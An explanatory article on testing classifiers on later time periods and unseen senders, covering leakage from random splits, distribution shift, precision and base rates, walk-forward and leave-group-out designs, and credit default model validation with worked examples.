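# Testing classifiers on later periods and unseen senders

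## Why accuracy on held-out data can overstate accuracy in use

A classifier is a program that assigns each example to one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, loan applicants into likely defaulters and likely repayers, or phone apps into malware and harmless software. Developers usually train a classifier on examples whose correct class, called the label, they already know. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs closely match those labels.

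Success on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will work on new ones, because a flexible model can memorise the examples it was trained on. Developers therefore run an out-of-sample test, in which they hold back part of the labelled data, train on the rest, and count the errors on the held-back part. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The standard version splits the examples at random, often with 80% going to training and 20% to the test.

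What developers want to know, though, is the error rate in use. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, define it as an average over the population that the classifier will meet after deployment:

R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))], for pairs (x, y) from P*

Here x is an example's features (such as an email's words, links and length), y is its label, f(x) is the classifier's answer, and P* is the deployment population. L is the loss, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The error rate on a test set estimates R(f) only if the test examples resemble draws from P*.

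Using held-out accuracy to estimate accuracy in use usually relies on the assumption that all examples, past and future, are independent and identically distributed. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* that this requires examples and their labels to have the same joint distribution at every moment, and earlier observations to carry no information about the next label. Email meets neither condition well, because senders write in batches and campaigns come and go. A random split hides this problem because it gives the training and test sets the same mix of senders and dates, even if future email will differ.

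### Near-copies on both sides of the split

From here on, "sender" means whoever or whatever produced an example, such as a company, an email domain, a borrower or a malware family. A sender's examples tend to resemble each other. A shop may send the same newsletter template every week with new products in it, and a phishing gang may send hundreds of slight variants of one lure. If a sender contributed five messages and each has a 20% chance of landing in the test set, the chance that a given test message has no other message from that sender in the training set is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600.

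When near-identical emails fall on both sides of a split, a classifier can get the test email right by matching it to the training copy, without having learned anything that would help with mail from an unfamiliar sender. *CyberCane* (2026), a study of phishing detection, gives this as its reason for keeping near-identical emails together. The problem occurs even in very small collections. In *Measure Before You Train* (2026), which describes a classifier for one person's inbox, the first split put 11 of 92 email threads on both sides and left 4 test emails with a near-duplicate in training. *A Gmail-Based Phishing Detection Prototype for Nigerian Fintech Emails Using Sender Checks* (2026) reports one error in 8,943 test emails. It also reports that some text still overlapped between the splits after duplicates were removed, so readers cannot tell from that score how the classifier would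 do on a new campaign.

The effect of the overlap varies widely. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026) covers the recognition of activities such as walking from motion sensors. One model's macro-F1 (a 0-to-1 score averaged over the classes) fell modestly, from 0.967 under a random split to 0.935 when each person's recordings were all in either the training set or the test set. In *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026), a classifier working from sensor readings fell from 0.885 to 0.653 when each series of images was kept together, which means that much of its score had come from recognising the series.

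How much leakage inflates the score also depends on the type of model. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) planted copies of test rows in the training data and compared six algorithms. The copies inflated the score least for naive Bayes, a simple method that cannot fit individual examples closely, and most for decision trees, which can.

Repeating the random split does not help. Baygin and colleagues point out that the scores may agree from one repetition to the next because every repetition shares the same fault. In their example of 600 brain-wave segments from 30 people, the sample size for a claim about new people is 30.

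Outsiders often cannot check whether a dataset's training and test sets come from separate sources. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) audited the 128 datasets in the UCR archive, a standard benchmark for classifying time series. In 41 of them, the training and test sets shared a relevant source or contained identical series. For another 65, there was too little information available to establish that the sources were separate.

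### Training on the test items' future

Random splits mix dates as well as senders across the training and test sets. A spam message of 3 March may land in the test set while messages from the same campaign, dated 4 and 5 March, land in training. A filter in use on 3 March could not have seen those later messages. This is a form of leakage, meaning information that reaches the classifier in training or tuning but would be missing in use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) state in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* that, for predictions about the future, the test set should contain nothing dated before the training set.

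Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes a flood of spam in April 2003 that advertised playing cards depicting "Iraq's Most Wanted". It ended quickly, and most of the words peculiar to it stopped being useful signs of spam. With a random split of that month's mail, the classifier would learn the campaign's vocabulary and then be tested on the same campaign. In use, the filter had to catch the first of those messages, and later the spam that followed them.

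Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, measured such a gap in a factory setting. Inspection machines flag suspected soldering faults on circuit boards, but most flags are false alarms, which a classifier is supposed to clear. The classifier had to miss at most 1% of the real defects while clearing at least 40% of the false alarms. Pfab and Rothering sorted their data by date and split the first half randomly into training and test sets. Two models met the requirement on average over ten runs, though results varied widely between runs. They then tested both models on the second half, divided into five consecutive slices. From the first slice onward, the models missed between 5% and 15% of the defects.

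The effect can be much smaller than in that case. Roth compared random with time-ordered testing on 14 tabular datasets with verified timestamps. Random testing gave a higher AUC, a measure of ranking defined below, by 0.023 on average. On benchmarks without real drift, the difference was close to zero.

### Four test conditions

New senders and later dates are separate difficulties, and a test can include either, both or neither. Haupt, Bender and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Identification of Email Tracking*, named the four combinations in a study of company newsletters:

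| | Same period as the training data | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Senders that contributed to training | Out-of-sample | Out-of-time |
| Senders that contributed nothing to training | Out-of-universe | Out-of-universe-and-time |

A random split yields only the top left cell, where the test data has the same period and senders as the training data. The top right cell covers a later period with the same senders, and the bottom left covers new senders in the original period. The bottom right cell changes both, so it is closest to the conditions in which a spam filter or fraud detector operates some months after release, at least for traffic from new senders.

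A classifier's result on one kind of test is a poor guide to its results on others. In one of the corpora re-examined in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026), a study of encrypted network traffic, random and time-ordered tests both gave a macro-F1 of about 0.78, while testing on unseen servers gave 0.588. Someone who had run only the later-period test on that corpus would have concluded that the classifier was robust.

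### What can change: P(x), P(y) and P(y|x)

Statisticians describe these differences between training and use as changes in probability distributions. P(x) is how often each kind of example occurs, P(y) is the share of each class, and P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the features. Souza and colleagues give the standard definitions.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs, while P(y|x), the probability of each label given an input, stays fixed. For example, a mailbox may receive more order confirmations and fewer personal letters in December than in June. Both are still legitimate, but a spam filter that often misclassifies confirmations will make more mistakes.

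Prior probability shift is a change in P(y), the proportion of each class, while P(x|y), the distribution of features within each class, stays fixed. Fawcett estimated the spam share of a mailbox in 2002 by combining one person's archive of spam with his own legitimate mail. The weekly share ranged from about 0.67 to 0.99. In a second user's mail, the daily share varied between 0.32 and 0.90 within a month.

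Concept shift is a change in the relation between features and labels, in the simplest case a change in P(y|x). For example, the words "nigeria" and "assistance" became strong signs of spam during the "Nigerian money" scam, which asked recipients to help move funds out of a Nigerian bank. The same message should therefore have received different spam scores before and during the scam.

The definitions separate changes that can occur together. A change in P(y), the share of mail that is spam, can also change P(y|x), the probability that a message with given features is spam. Suppose a word occurs in 10% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, and these rates stay fixed. When half of all mail is spam, a message with that word is spam with probability 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or 91%. When spam falls to a fifth of all mail, the probability falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.008), or 71%.

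These changes can happen without any time passing. When a relief charity starts writing to a mailbox, it will use the word "assistance" in honest messages, and for a filter trained without any charities, that changes P(y|x) the same day. Such changes are called temporal drift when they happen over time.

### What the gap does to accuracy in use

Take a spam filter with an accuracy of 99% on mail from known senders and 80% on mail from new ones, and suppose that 40% of future mail comes from new senders. Then

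accuracy in use = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.914

Accuracy is 99% on a random test set because every sender in it also appears in the training data. In use, accuracy drops to 91.4%. Errors rise from 10 per thousand messages to 86, and 80 of those 86 are on messages from new senders.

The weight in this formula is the share of messages, not of senders, so one new sender who writes ten thousand times matters more than a thousand new senders who write once each. The formula also assumes that the filter stays 99% accurate on known senders as time passes. A tester could avoid that assumption by taking both accuracies from the right-hand column of the grid, using the out-of-time figure for known senders and the out-of-universe-and-time figure for new ones.

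### The measures

Accuracy, the share of examples that a classifier gets right, can mislead when one class is rare. Pfab and Rothering included a dummy model that always answered "false alarm", the more common class. It was 99.2% accurate but caught no defects. Most evaluations therefore also report other measures.

Most classifiers give each example a score and flag the examples that score above a threshold. An example is positive if it belongs to the class the classifier is meant to detect, and negative otherwise. Sensitivity is the share of positive examples that the classifier flags, specificity is the share of negative examples that it does not flag, and precision is the share of flagged examples that are positive.

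AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so it needs no threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike overall accuracy, overall AUC cannot be calculated by averaging across groups of senders as in the sum above. A classifier can rank examples perfectly within both known and new senders, yet have an AUC below 1 on the two groups together if it scores all new senders too high.

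Precision depends on the base rate, the share of positive examples in the population:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

*Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models* (Zeynalov and Mammadli, 2026) reports counts that fit the formula. Its classifier predicts which outgoing text messages a phone carrier will mark as spam. On 10,000 spam and 10,000 delivered messages, at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier caught 9,128 of the spam messages and wrongly flagged 2,652 of the delivered ones. Its sensitivity was therefore 91.3%, its specificity 73.5% and its precision 77.5%.

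Half of those test messages were spam, by design. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be 28% in traffic that is 10% spam. In traffic that is 5% spam, it would be 15%, meaning more than five in six flagged messages would be legitimate. Raising the threshold to 0.80 cuts the false flags from 2,652 to 1,024 but lowers sensitivity to 57%. All these figures probably overstate the model's performance, since Zeynalov and Mammadli do not rule out overlap between this test set and the data used to validate the model.

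Changes in the base rate also complicate comparisons between periods. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that accuracy and precision change with the class shares even when the classifier is unchanged. A fall in precision from spring to autumn may mean only that a smaller share of the mail was spam. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not change under a pure prior probability shift, so they are better for comparing periods.

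### When a random split is the right test

A random split is the correct design when future examples will come from the same senders under the same conditions. Suppose someone labels a random 5,000 emails from an archive of 100,000 by hand and wants a classifier to label the other 95,000. A random split of the 5,000 gives a fair estimate of the classifier's accuracy, even if some test emails are near-copies of training emails, because the unlabelled emails also have near-copies among the labelled ones. Holding out whole senders would underestimate that accuracy.

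Under Kapoor and Narayanan's definition, dependence between training and test examples counts as leakage unless the claim concerns a population with the same dependence. *Beyond IID* (2026), which presents a benchmark for tabular data, gives the example of two analysts who use the same card transactions. One is looking for past fraud in the historical pool and can split the data at random. The other wants to stop new fraud as it happens, so she needs to test on later transactions. A random split would give her too high a score for any model that relies on the leaked information.

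## How later-period and unseen-sender test sets are built

Before splitting the data, the tester should write down whose messages the classifier will handle, how long after training it will be used, and how often its developers will retrain it, because the test has to imitate that use. If a company retrains a filter every month for its own mailboxes, most of the mail will come from senders already in the training data, so a one-month out-of-time test comes close to real conditions. A vendor that trains a filter once on ten customers' mail and sells it to hundreds of other firms for a year needs a test with unseen senders and a long later period.

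### What counts as one sender

The next choice is the grouping unit, whose examples must all go on the same side of the split. In medicine it is usually the patient. *REFORMS* (2023), a checklist for research that uses machine learning, recommends putting all of a patient's samples on the same side. For email it could be, from narrow to broad, the address, the domain, the company, the campaign, or the supplier that designs or sends mail for many companies.

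If the unit used to split the data is too narrow, near-copies of training messages can end up in the test set. Suppose a shop sends offers from one address and order news from another, both in the same template. A split by address can put the offers in training and the order news in the test, so the classifier is tested on a template it was trained on. Splitting by domain prevents this unless the shop uses two domains. Splitting by company solves that problem, but a mailing agency may still use one template for thirty clients. For phishing, addresses and domains are nearly useless as units because attackers change them from batch to batch, so splitting by campaign is better.

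A unit can also be too broad. The right unit is the broadest level at which future senders will be new. Millions of unrelated people share a free email provider's domain, and a split by domain would put them all on one side. Grouping the agency's thirty clients together makes the test harder than real use if many future senders will also be clients of that agency.

Records often don't show which senders share a supplier. Kapoor and Narayanan note in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* that dependence between examples is hard to handle in general, because researchers may not know its structure. A search for near-duplicate messages finds some of the connections missing from the records. The tester strips names, numbers and links from each message, compares the remaining wording across the split, and inspects the pairs that overlap by more than, say, 90%. If a pair shows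 that two senders are related, the tester puts both senders on the same side of the split. If it is an isolated copy, deleting the training copy is enough. All this has to happen before any oversampling (adding copies of rare-class examples to balance the classes), because oversampling before the split puts copies of the same example on both sides.

### Timestamps, cut dates and gaps

An email contains a date set by the sender's software and a time added by each mail server on its route. Senders can falsify their date, so the receiving server's time is more reliable. Dates can be hard to find in ready-made datasets. Roth searched 1,853 datasets for columns with time-related names and found 129. Of these, 92 held currency prices, and only 14 of the other 37 had genuine timestamps. The rest had columns such as "hours-per-week", which don't record when an example occurred.

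The cut date separates the training data from the test data. The test period should last about as long as the released classifier will run before its next retraining, and both classes should cover the same months on each side of the cut. The tester should fix the date before seeing any scores, since trying many cut dates is likely to turn up one that makes the classifier look better than it is.

Many labels arrive late. In card fraud, for example, investigators have time to check only a few alerts. Labels for the vast majority of payments come several days later, when customers have had a chance to report payments they did not make (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015). Training on everything up to the evening before the test period therefore uses labels that nobody would have had that evening. A gap between the training and test periods, at least as long as the usual delay, prevents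 this.

*Baseline fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, trains on simulated payments from 25 to 31 July 2018, skips a week, and tests on payments from 8 to 14 August. It also removes from each test day the cards that the bank would already know had been used for fraud. The training week has 67,240 payments, 598 of them fraudulent. The data average about 85 frauds a day, so a full test week would have nearly 600. Only 385 remain after the removal, which suggests that roughly a third of the test frauds would otherwise have been on cards the bank had already identified.

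A one-week gap is a simplification, since some frauds go unnoticed for months. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* points out that if the gap is too short for the slowest labels, the labels that have arrived will over-represent whichever class is confirmed first. Some labels never arrive. For example, a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Labelling a random share of all cases solves this problem, which a longer gap cannot, but it leaves a smaller sample.

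The gap can also be wrong because of how software measures it. scikit-learn's *TimeSeriesSplit*, a standard Python tool, measures the gap in examples, not days. At the handbook's rate of about 9,600 payments a day, a gap of 1,000 examples lasts two and a half hours. *TimeGapSplit*, in sklego's model selection module, takes durations instead.

### Features, tuning and the threshold

Features must also use only past information. For example, the feature "share of this sender's earlier mail that recipients marked as spam" may use only the labels that had arrived by the date of the message being classified. Scaling, which puts features on a common range using their mean and spread, should likewise take the mean and spread from the training data alone. *REFORMS* counts scaling the training and test data together as leakage.

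These two mistakes do very different amounts of harm. When Roth fitted scaling on all the data, AUC hardly changed. Target encoding, which replaces a category (such as a sender's domain) with the average label of its examples, raised AUC by 0.021 on average when it included the test labels. Roth measured both effects with random splits, so the near-zero result for scaling may not carry over to drifting data, where the later period's mean could reveal the direction of the drift. Fitting scaling only on past data avoids this risk and has no drawback.

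Developers use a separate set of tuning data to choose between models and settings, such as the depth of a decision tree. If the tuning data come from a random split, developers will pick settings that suit familiar senders and dates. The tuning data should therefore be built like the test data, with unseen senders if the test has them, the same gap after the training period, and a period of the same length. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Validation strategies* does this for time by shifting the training and test periods two weeks earlier, so that it trains on 11 to 17 July and tunes on 25 to 31 July. For a tree of depth 2, the tuning week gave a good estimate of test performance, with an AUC of 0.775 against 0.763 in the test week. But one week was too little for choosing the depth. AUC in the tuning week was highest at depth 50, where the test AUC was 0.788, while the best test AUC was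 0.817, at depth 6.

The usual time-ordered split trains on the oldest data and tunes on the newest data before the test period. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) found that choosing the tuning data at random instead improved later performance by an average of 2.17% across 11 methods on a benchmark of time-stamped tables, but raised the standard deviation of the scores by 154%. Part of the explanation is that the usual split withholds the most recent examples from training. In a separate comparison of three methods, training on more recent examples improved performance by 1.62%. Performance also fell by 0.59% when the tuning data was closer in time to the training data than the test data was. Cai and Ye's own split trains on the newest data and tunes on older data, about as far in time from the training data as the test data is. It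 improved performance by 2.18% and raised the standard deviation by only 17%. Their results support tuning on data as far in time from the training data as the test data is, but not always tuning on the newest data.

The tester chooses the threshold last, using the tuning data and a stated rule, for example the lowest threshold that flags at most 1% of legitimate mail, and writes it down before opening the test set. Trying several thresholds on the test set and reporting the best one inflates the result. Roth measured the same problem in model selection, where picking the best of ten configurations by test score raised AUC by 0.040 on average compared with picking one at random. Roth attributes roughly 90% of the gain to luck with about 1,900 examples, the typical size in the collection Roth studied, whereas about 90% of it reflected real differences between the models with 10,000 examples.

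### Twelve senders over six months

These rules can be applied to an invented dataset in which twelve companies, A to L, each send 10 emails a month from January to June, 720 in total. The tester puts the cut at the end of April, leaves May as the gap because labels take up to a month to arrive, and tests on June. K and L share a mailing agency and a template, so they must stay together. The tester holds out I, J, K and L and trains on the other eight senders. From each of those eight, the tester also sets aside 2 emails a month at random for the out-of-sample test.

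| Part | Senders | Months | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A–H | January–April | 8 × 4 × 8 = 256 |
| Out-of-sample test | A–H | January–April | 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 |
| Out-of-time test | A–H | June | 8 × 10 = 80 |
| Out-of-universe test | I–L | January–April | 4 × 4 × 10 = 160 |
| Out-of-universe-and-time test | I–L | June | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| Discarded | A–L | May | 12 × 10 = 120 |

A single model, trained on 256 emails, takes all four tests. Differences between its scores therefore cannot come from differences in training data.

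A tester who wants only the out-of-universe-and-time result can return the 64 out-of-sample emails to training. The model then trains on 320 emails and is tested on 40, and the other 360, half the collection, are unused. Statisticians who study measurements taken at many places and times have the same problem, with places instead of senders. They call this design leave-location-and-time-out. The R package *mlr3spatiotempcv* (2021) implements it by drawing a test set and then dropping from training every observation that shares a place or a time with it. *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (2024) also defines leave-time-out and leave-location-out, which separate only times or only places. These designs rotate through the time blocks, so a spam filter tested this way could be trained on emails sent after those in its test set, which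 is impossible in real use.

The tuning data must come from the 256 training emails. To copy the design of the test, the tester could train on senders A to F in January and February, skip March, and tune on G and H in April. That leaves 96 emails for training and 16 for tuning. Sixteen emails from two senders are too few for choosing settings, but the tester can hold out each of the four pairs of senders in turn, which gives 64 tuning emails from eight senders. The tester then trains the model on all 256 emails with the chosen settings.

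Senders I to L were already writing in January, so the tester had to remove their early mail from training. Mail from a company that first wrote in June would go into the out-of-universe-and-time test without shrinking the training set. A large collection may have enough such newcomers to fill the test, and they also more closely resemble the new senders that a filter handles in use.

### Single cuts, moving windows and matrices

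A single cut gives a single later period, and June may have been an unusual month. Walk-forward testing, a practice from credit-risk modelling, repeats the exercise: train on data up to a date, test on the next period, then move the date forward. An expanding window keeps all the old data each time, while a sliding window drops the oldest. With the one-month gap, the invented dataset allows these tests:

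| Test month | Expanding window trains on | Two-month sliding window trains on |
|---|---|---|
| March | January | (too little data) |
| April | January–February | January–February |
| May | January–March | February–March |
| June | January–April | March–April |

scikit-learn's tool expands the window by default and slides it if the user sets a maximum training size. The choice should follow what the developers will do after release. The Fraud Detection Handbook says that fraud systems usually discard older data because fraud patterns change, which calls for a sliding window.

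Expanding windows also mix the effect of drift with the effect of training-set size. Early models may do badly only because they train on little data, and the later growth of the training set may hide the effect of drift. Roth separated the two with a control that used the same training sizes but shuffled the dates, which isolated the effect of time order. For card fraud, the effect was 0.12 AUC on a subsample of 20,000 payments, but only 0.013 on all 284,000 after the control for size.

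A matrix of training periods against test periods gives the fullest picture. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, divide the timeline into K periods and train K models, where model i learns from all data up to the end of period i. They then test every model on every period:

M(i, j) = performance of the model trained through period i, on data from period j

For periods inside the training range, the test set is a 30% share that no model trains on. Cells with j = i give performance on the most recent training period, and cells with j > i give performance on later periods. Each row shows how one model's performance changes over time. Each column compares all the models on the same period, which reveals periods that are hard even for models trained through them.

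One dataset has 37,921 yearbook portraits of American high-school students from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to classify the student's sex. The best convolutional networks, a common design for images, scored about 93% on the last period in their training data and averaged 79% on later ones. A small, simple network fell only from 69% to 62%. The convolutional networks lost more accuracy but were still far more accurate on later periods on average. These averages combine tests a few years after training with tests many decades after, so the cells just past the diagonal are the most relevant for developers who retrain every year.

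### One sender at a time, or several

The tester can also rotate the held-out senders so that each sender is unseen in one test. In the invented dataset, leaving out one sender at a time requires 12 models. Each model trains on 440 emails that 11 senders sent from January to April, and is tested on the twelfth sender's 10 emails from June. Leaving out groups of four requires three models, each with 320 training emails and 40 test emails. Both methods test all 120 June emails. *Prediction & Model Evaluation for Space-Time Data* (2020) treats them as one method that divides locations into K groups, with one location per group as the extreme case.

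Leaving out one sender at a time keeps the training set close to its final size. But the test is unreliable when senders are related, because when K is held out, L's copies of the template are still in the training set. Many measures can also be undefined for a single sender. If a phishing gang sends only phishing, its mail has no negative examples, so specificity and AUC can't be computed. Holding out groups that include senders of both classes avoids undefined measures and requires fewer models.

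Either way, each model is trained on fewer senders than the released model will be. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) describes the resulting errors in performance estimates for heart recordings from several sources. Random splits overstate performance on a new source, while leaving out whole sources tends to understate it. The understatement is hard to reduce by adding folds, because that would require more sources. If both patterns hold, performance on a new source lies between the two estimates.

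### Retraining before release

The model used in the four tests was trained on emails from 8 of the 12 senders, none later than April. June's labels are complete at the end of July, so if this model were released on 1 August, its newest training email would be three months old. The alternative is to retrain with the same settings on all 720 emails. *Train, validate and test partitions for out-of-time performance take planning and thought* argues for this on the grounds that tests serve to choose a model's settings, such as the depth of a tree, and that once those are fixed there is little reason to withhold data from the estimation of everything else. The article quotes a textbook and a set of lecture notes in support, but both refer to retraining on the whole training set. Adding the test set goes further, because it leaves no unseen data on which to check the result.

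The test scores come from the model before retraining, not the one that will be released. They are evidence about the procedure, showing how well these features and settings worked on this kind of data after a one-month gap. The released model will probably do somewhat better, since its training data includes four more senders and newer mail, and Cai and Ye found that newer training data helped on average. But it could do worse if a batch of June labels was wrong or one campaign dominated that month, and the existing scores would not show this.

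Retraining can shift all the scores, so a threshold of 0.8 that flagged 1% of legitimate mail before might flag 3% afterwards. Reapplying the rule used to choose the threshold is safer than keeping the same number, but it requires some recent mail that the new model has not trained on. Developers who intend to retrain regularly can also test their retraining routine with walk-forward testing, where every score comes from a freshly retrained model. If a customer or regulator wants evidence about the exact model in service, the developers have to release the model they tested, or hold back the retrained one until they have labelled enough later mail to test it.

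### A breath test that separates patients and weeks

*Breath-Dx* (Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these rules to an electronic nose, which screens for disease by recording how 17 sensor channels react to a person's breath. The team collected breath from 1,234 people over 13 weeks. The sensors drift enough that a model trained to guess the day of measurement from the readings alone had a median error of two to three days over a 71-day range. The benchmark therefore puts each patient and each week entirely in either the training set or the test set. Switching from a random split to this one lowered AUC from 0.812 to 0.746 for lung cancer, from 0.831 to 0.767 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and from 0.751 to 0.698 for hepatitis.

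Each person gave only one breath sample, so a random split already kept patients apart. The drop therefore reflects the separation of weeks and doesn't measure what separating patients adds. Only the tuberculosis test uses data that all come after the training data. The lung cancer test uses weeks 8 to 10, while training includes weeks 11 to 13, and the diabetes test uses the first three weeks. Poddiakov and colleagues drew their tuning data at random from the training weeks. The 0.746 for lung cancer is the best of 19 combinations of model and features on the same test weeks, so some of it is probably luck.

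The tuberculosis data show why the weeks had to be separate. All the tuberculosis patients came from a second clinic in weeks 12 and 13, when the only other participants were healthy. Under a random split, a classifier could have found most of them by recognising sensor readings typical of the later weeks, because nearly everyone else had given breath samples earlier. The benchmark's test set contains only week 13, when the healthy participants' readings were just as late. On this test set, 18 of the 19 combinations had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.60.

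## Credit default models: testing on later years and other firms

A default model estimates the probability that a borrower will stop repaying within some period, often a year. Lenders use the estimates to decide whether to grant a loan and how to price it. Under the Basel II rules of 2004, banks could also use their own estimates, with their supervisor's approval, to calculate how much capital they had to hold. A model that failed on later years or on other firms could therefore leave a bank short of capital.

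Random splits work badly for company data. A typical dataset has one row per firm per year, and a firm's balance sheet in 2005 looks much like the one from 2004. If the label is "defaults within five years", a firm that failed in 2007 contributes several similar rows, all positive. A random split puts these near-copies in both the training and test sets. Keeping each firm's rows together prevents that, but the test firms still faced the same economic conditions as the training firms. Modellers also often trained on listed companies, whose accounts and defaults are public, and then wanted to apply the model to private ones.

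In 2000, Jorge Sobehart, Sean Keenan and Roger Stein of the rating agency Moody's published a method for validating default models, which Stein developed in papers of 2002 and 2007. The 2007 paper, *Benchmarking default prediction models*, distinguishes a model's power, or how well it ranks borrowers by risk, from its calibration, or how well its probabilities match later default rates. Stein proposes measuring both in a way that withstands changes in the historical period and in the make-up of the sample of firms. Out-of-time tests deal with the first change and out-of-universe tests with the second. In finance, a universe is the set of firms that an analysis covers. Haupt and colleagues later used the same terms for email.

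### Walk-forward testing with pooled predictions

*Train, validate and test partitions for out-of-time performance take planning and thought* describes Stein's version of walk-forward testing, in which the modeller pools the predictions from all the test periods. If she has data from 2006 to 2020 and first trains on 2006–2010, she gets ten years of scores, for 2011 to 2020. She then calculates AUC, or another measure, once on all ten years together. She repeats this for each candidate model and keeps the one with the best pooled result.

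Pooling years helps because a single year has few defaults. With 20 defaults among 1,000 firms, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.06 by the usual approximation, so the true value could easily be 0.72 or 0.88. Pooling ten such years reduces the standard error to about 0.02 if defaults are independent of each other.

But a pooled AUC measures something different from a yearly one. It compares every defaulter with every survivor, including survivors from other years. If year t has d(t) defaulters and n(t) survivors, then

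share of pairs from the same year = Σ d(t) n(t) / [Σ d(t) × Σ n(t)]

With ten years of equal size and equal default rates, 10% of the pairs of defaulters and survivors come from the same year. Ranking the other 90% correctly depends on whether scores are comparable across years. Suppose a model gives survivors 0.10 and defaulters 0.30 in one year, then is retrained and gives survivors 0.02 and defaulters 0.08 in the next. Both yearly AUCs are 1, but the second year's defaulters score below the first year's survivors, so with equal numbers in both years the pooled AUC is 0.75.

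Whether that loss matters depends on how the lender uses the scores. A lender that refuses anyone above a fixed probability of default needs scores comparable across years. One that refuses the riskiest tenth of applicants each year needs only a good ranking within the year, so yearly AUCs suit that lender better.

*Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives* (2026) tests a stress score drawn from the text of listed US companies' annual reports, and takes a weighted average of the results across yearly test windows. The model with this score had a weighted AUC of 0.888 for bankruptcy within a year, against 0.842 for a baseline of five financial variables. The tenth of firms it ranked riskiest contained 70% of the bankruptcies, against 55% for the baseline. A weighted average can hide one very poor year, so the yearly figures are worth reporting too.

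When modellers use walk-forward testing to choose between candidates, the winner's score is again partly luck, because all the candidates are tested on the same years. *Train, validate and test partitions* suggests holding out part of the test data. Keeping the last year or two out of both training and selection would do this and also provide a final out-of-time test.

These tests do not separate new firms from old ones, because many of the firms scored for 2012 were already in the training data. An out-of-universe test would still need a group of firms excluded from every training window.

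### Few defaults, and most of them in bad years

The standard error above assumed independent defaults, but a recession pushes many firms into default together. The Basel Committee, an international body of banking supervisors, published *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), which treats the scarcity and correlation of defaults as a major obstacle to testing default probabilities. The studies largely reflect their individual authors' views and are not official guidance.

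A hypothetical bank has 1,000 borrowers, and its model gives each a 2% probability of default in a given year. That is correct on average, because 1% default in three years out of four and 5% in the fourth. If defaults were independent with a constant probability of 2%, more than 31 would occur in fewer than one year in a hundred, so a tester who assumes independence might reject the model whenever the count passes 31. About 50 borrowers default in a bad year, so this tester would then reject the model even though its long-run average is right.

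If the tester allows for the correlation and accepts up to, say, 60 defaults, a model that predicts a 2% default rate for borrowers who default at a steady 4% would also pass, with about 40 defaults a year. The Basel studies conclude more generally that tests that assume independence reject good models, while tests that allow for correlation catch only fairly obvious errors. The tests would be weak even with the five years of data that Basel II required as a minimum.

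Test results also depend on the type of rating. Some banks rate borrowers on current conditions ("point-in-time"), while others try to keep a borrower's grade steady through booms and recessions ("through-the-cycle"). For a through-the-cycle grade, the probability of default in the coming year tends to be below the long-run average at the peak of the cycle and above it in the trough. An out-of-time test on one year can therefore make an accurate through-the-cycle grade look too cautious or too optimistic.

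Recessions mostly affect a model's calibration. If a recession doubles every borrower's risk of default, the ranking of borrowers stays the same, so AUC may barely change even though the predicted probabilities are far too low. But the ranking can get worse if the recession raises the risk for builders and not for grocers. A test on a million loans from a single year covers only one state of the economy, even if its standard error is small.

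The Basel studies conclude that statistical tests alone cannot validate a rating system, although banks should still run them to find weaknesses. The studies also recommend comparing the system's estimates with those from other sources, such as another bank or a rating agency.

### One bank's loans or the whole system's

A lender building a model often has to choose between training on its own loans, whose borrowers resemble its future customers, and training on a much larger set of loans from many lenders. *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk* (Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of Brazil's central bank, tested how well earlier results guide that choice. The study used about 200,000 loans a month made by 425 institutions to micro and small businesses. A loan counted as a default if it was at least 90 days overdue.

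For each March and September from 2014 to 2017, they trained one full model on loans from all institutions and six narrow models, one for each of the five largest banks and one for the remaining institutions together. All were LASSO regressions, which limit overfitting by shrinking the weights of less useful variables, often to zero. Each used 114 variables about the loan and the borrower. Eight dates and six groups of lenders gave 48 comparisons between a narrow model and the full one.

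Yoshida and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its predictions and defaults, coded as 1 for default and 0 otherwise. They call one minus this correlation "model risk". The narrow model scored higher in 46 of the 48 comparisons on the training loans (an in-sample test), and in 42 of the 48 on held-out loans from the same month.

Twelve months later, the model with the better in-sample result won only 26 of the 48 out-of-time comparisons (54.2%), which is close to chance. Choosing by performance on randomly held-out loans was somewhat more reliable. It picked the later winner in 30 cases (62.5%), but still picked the wrong model more than a third of the time.

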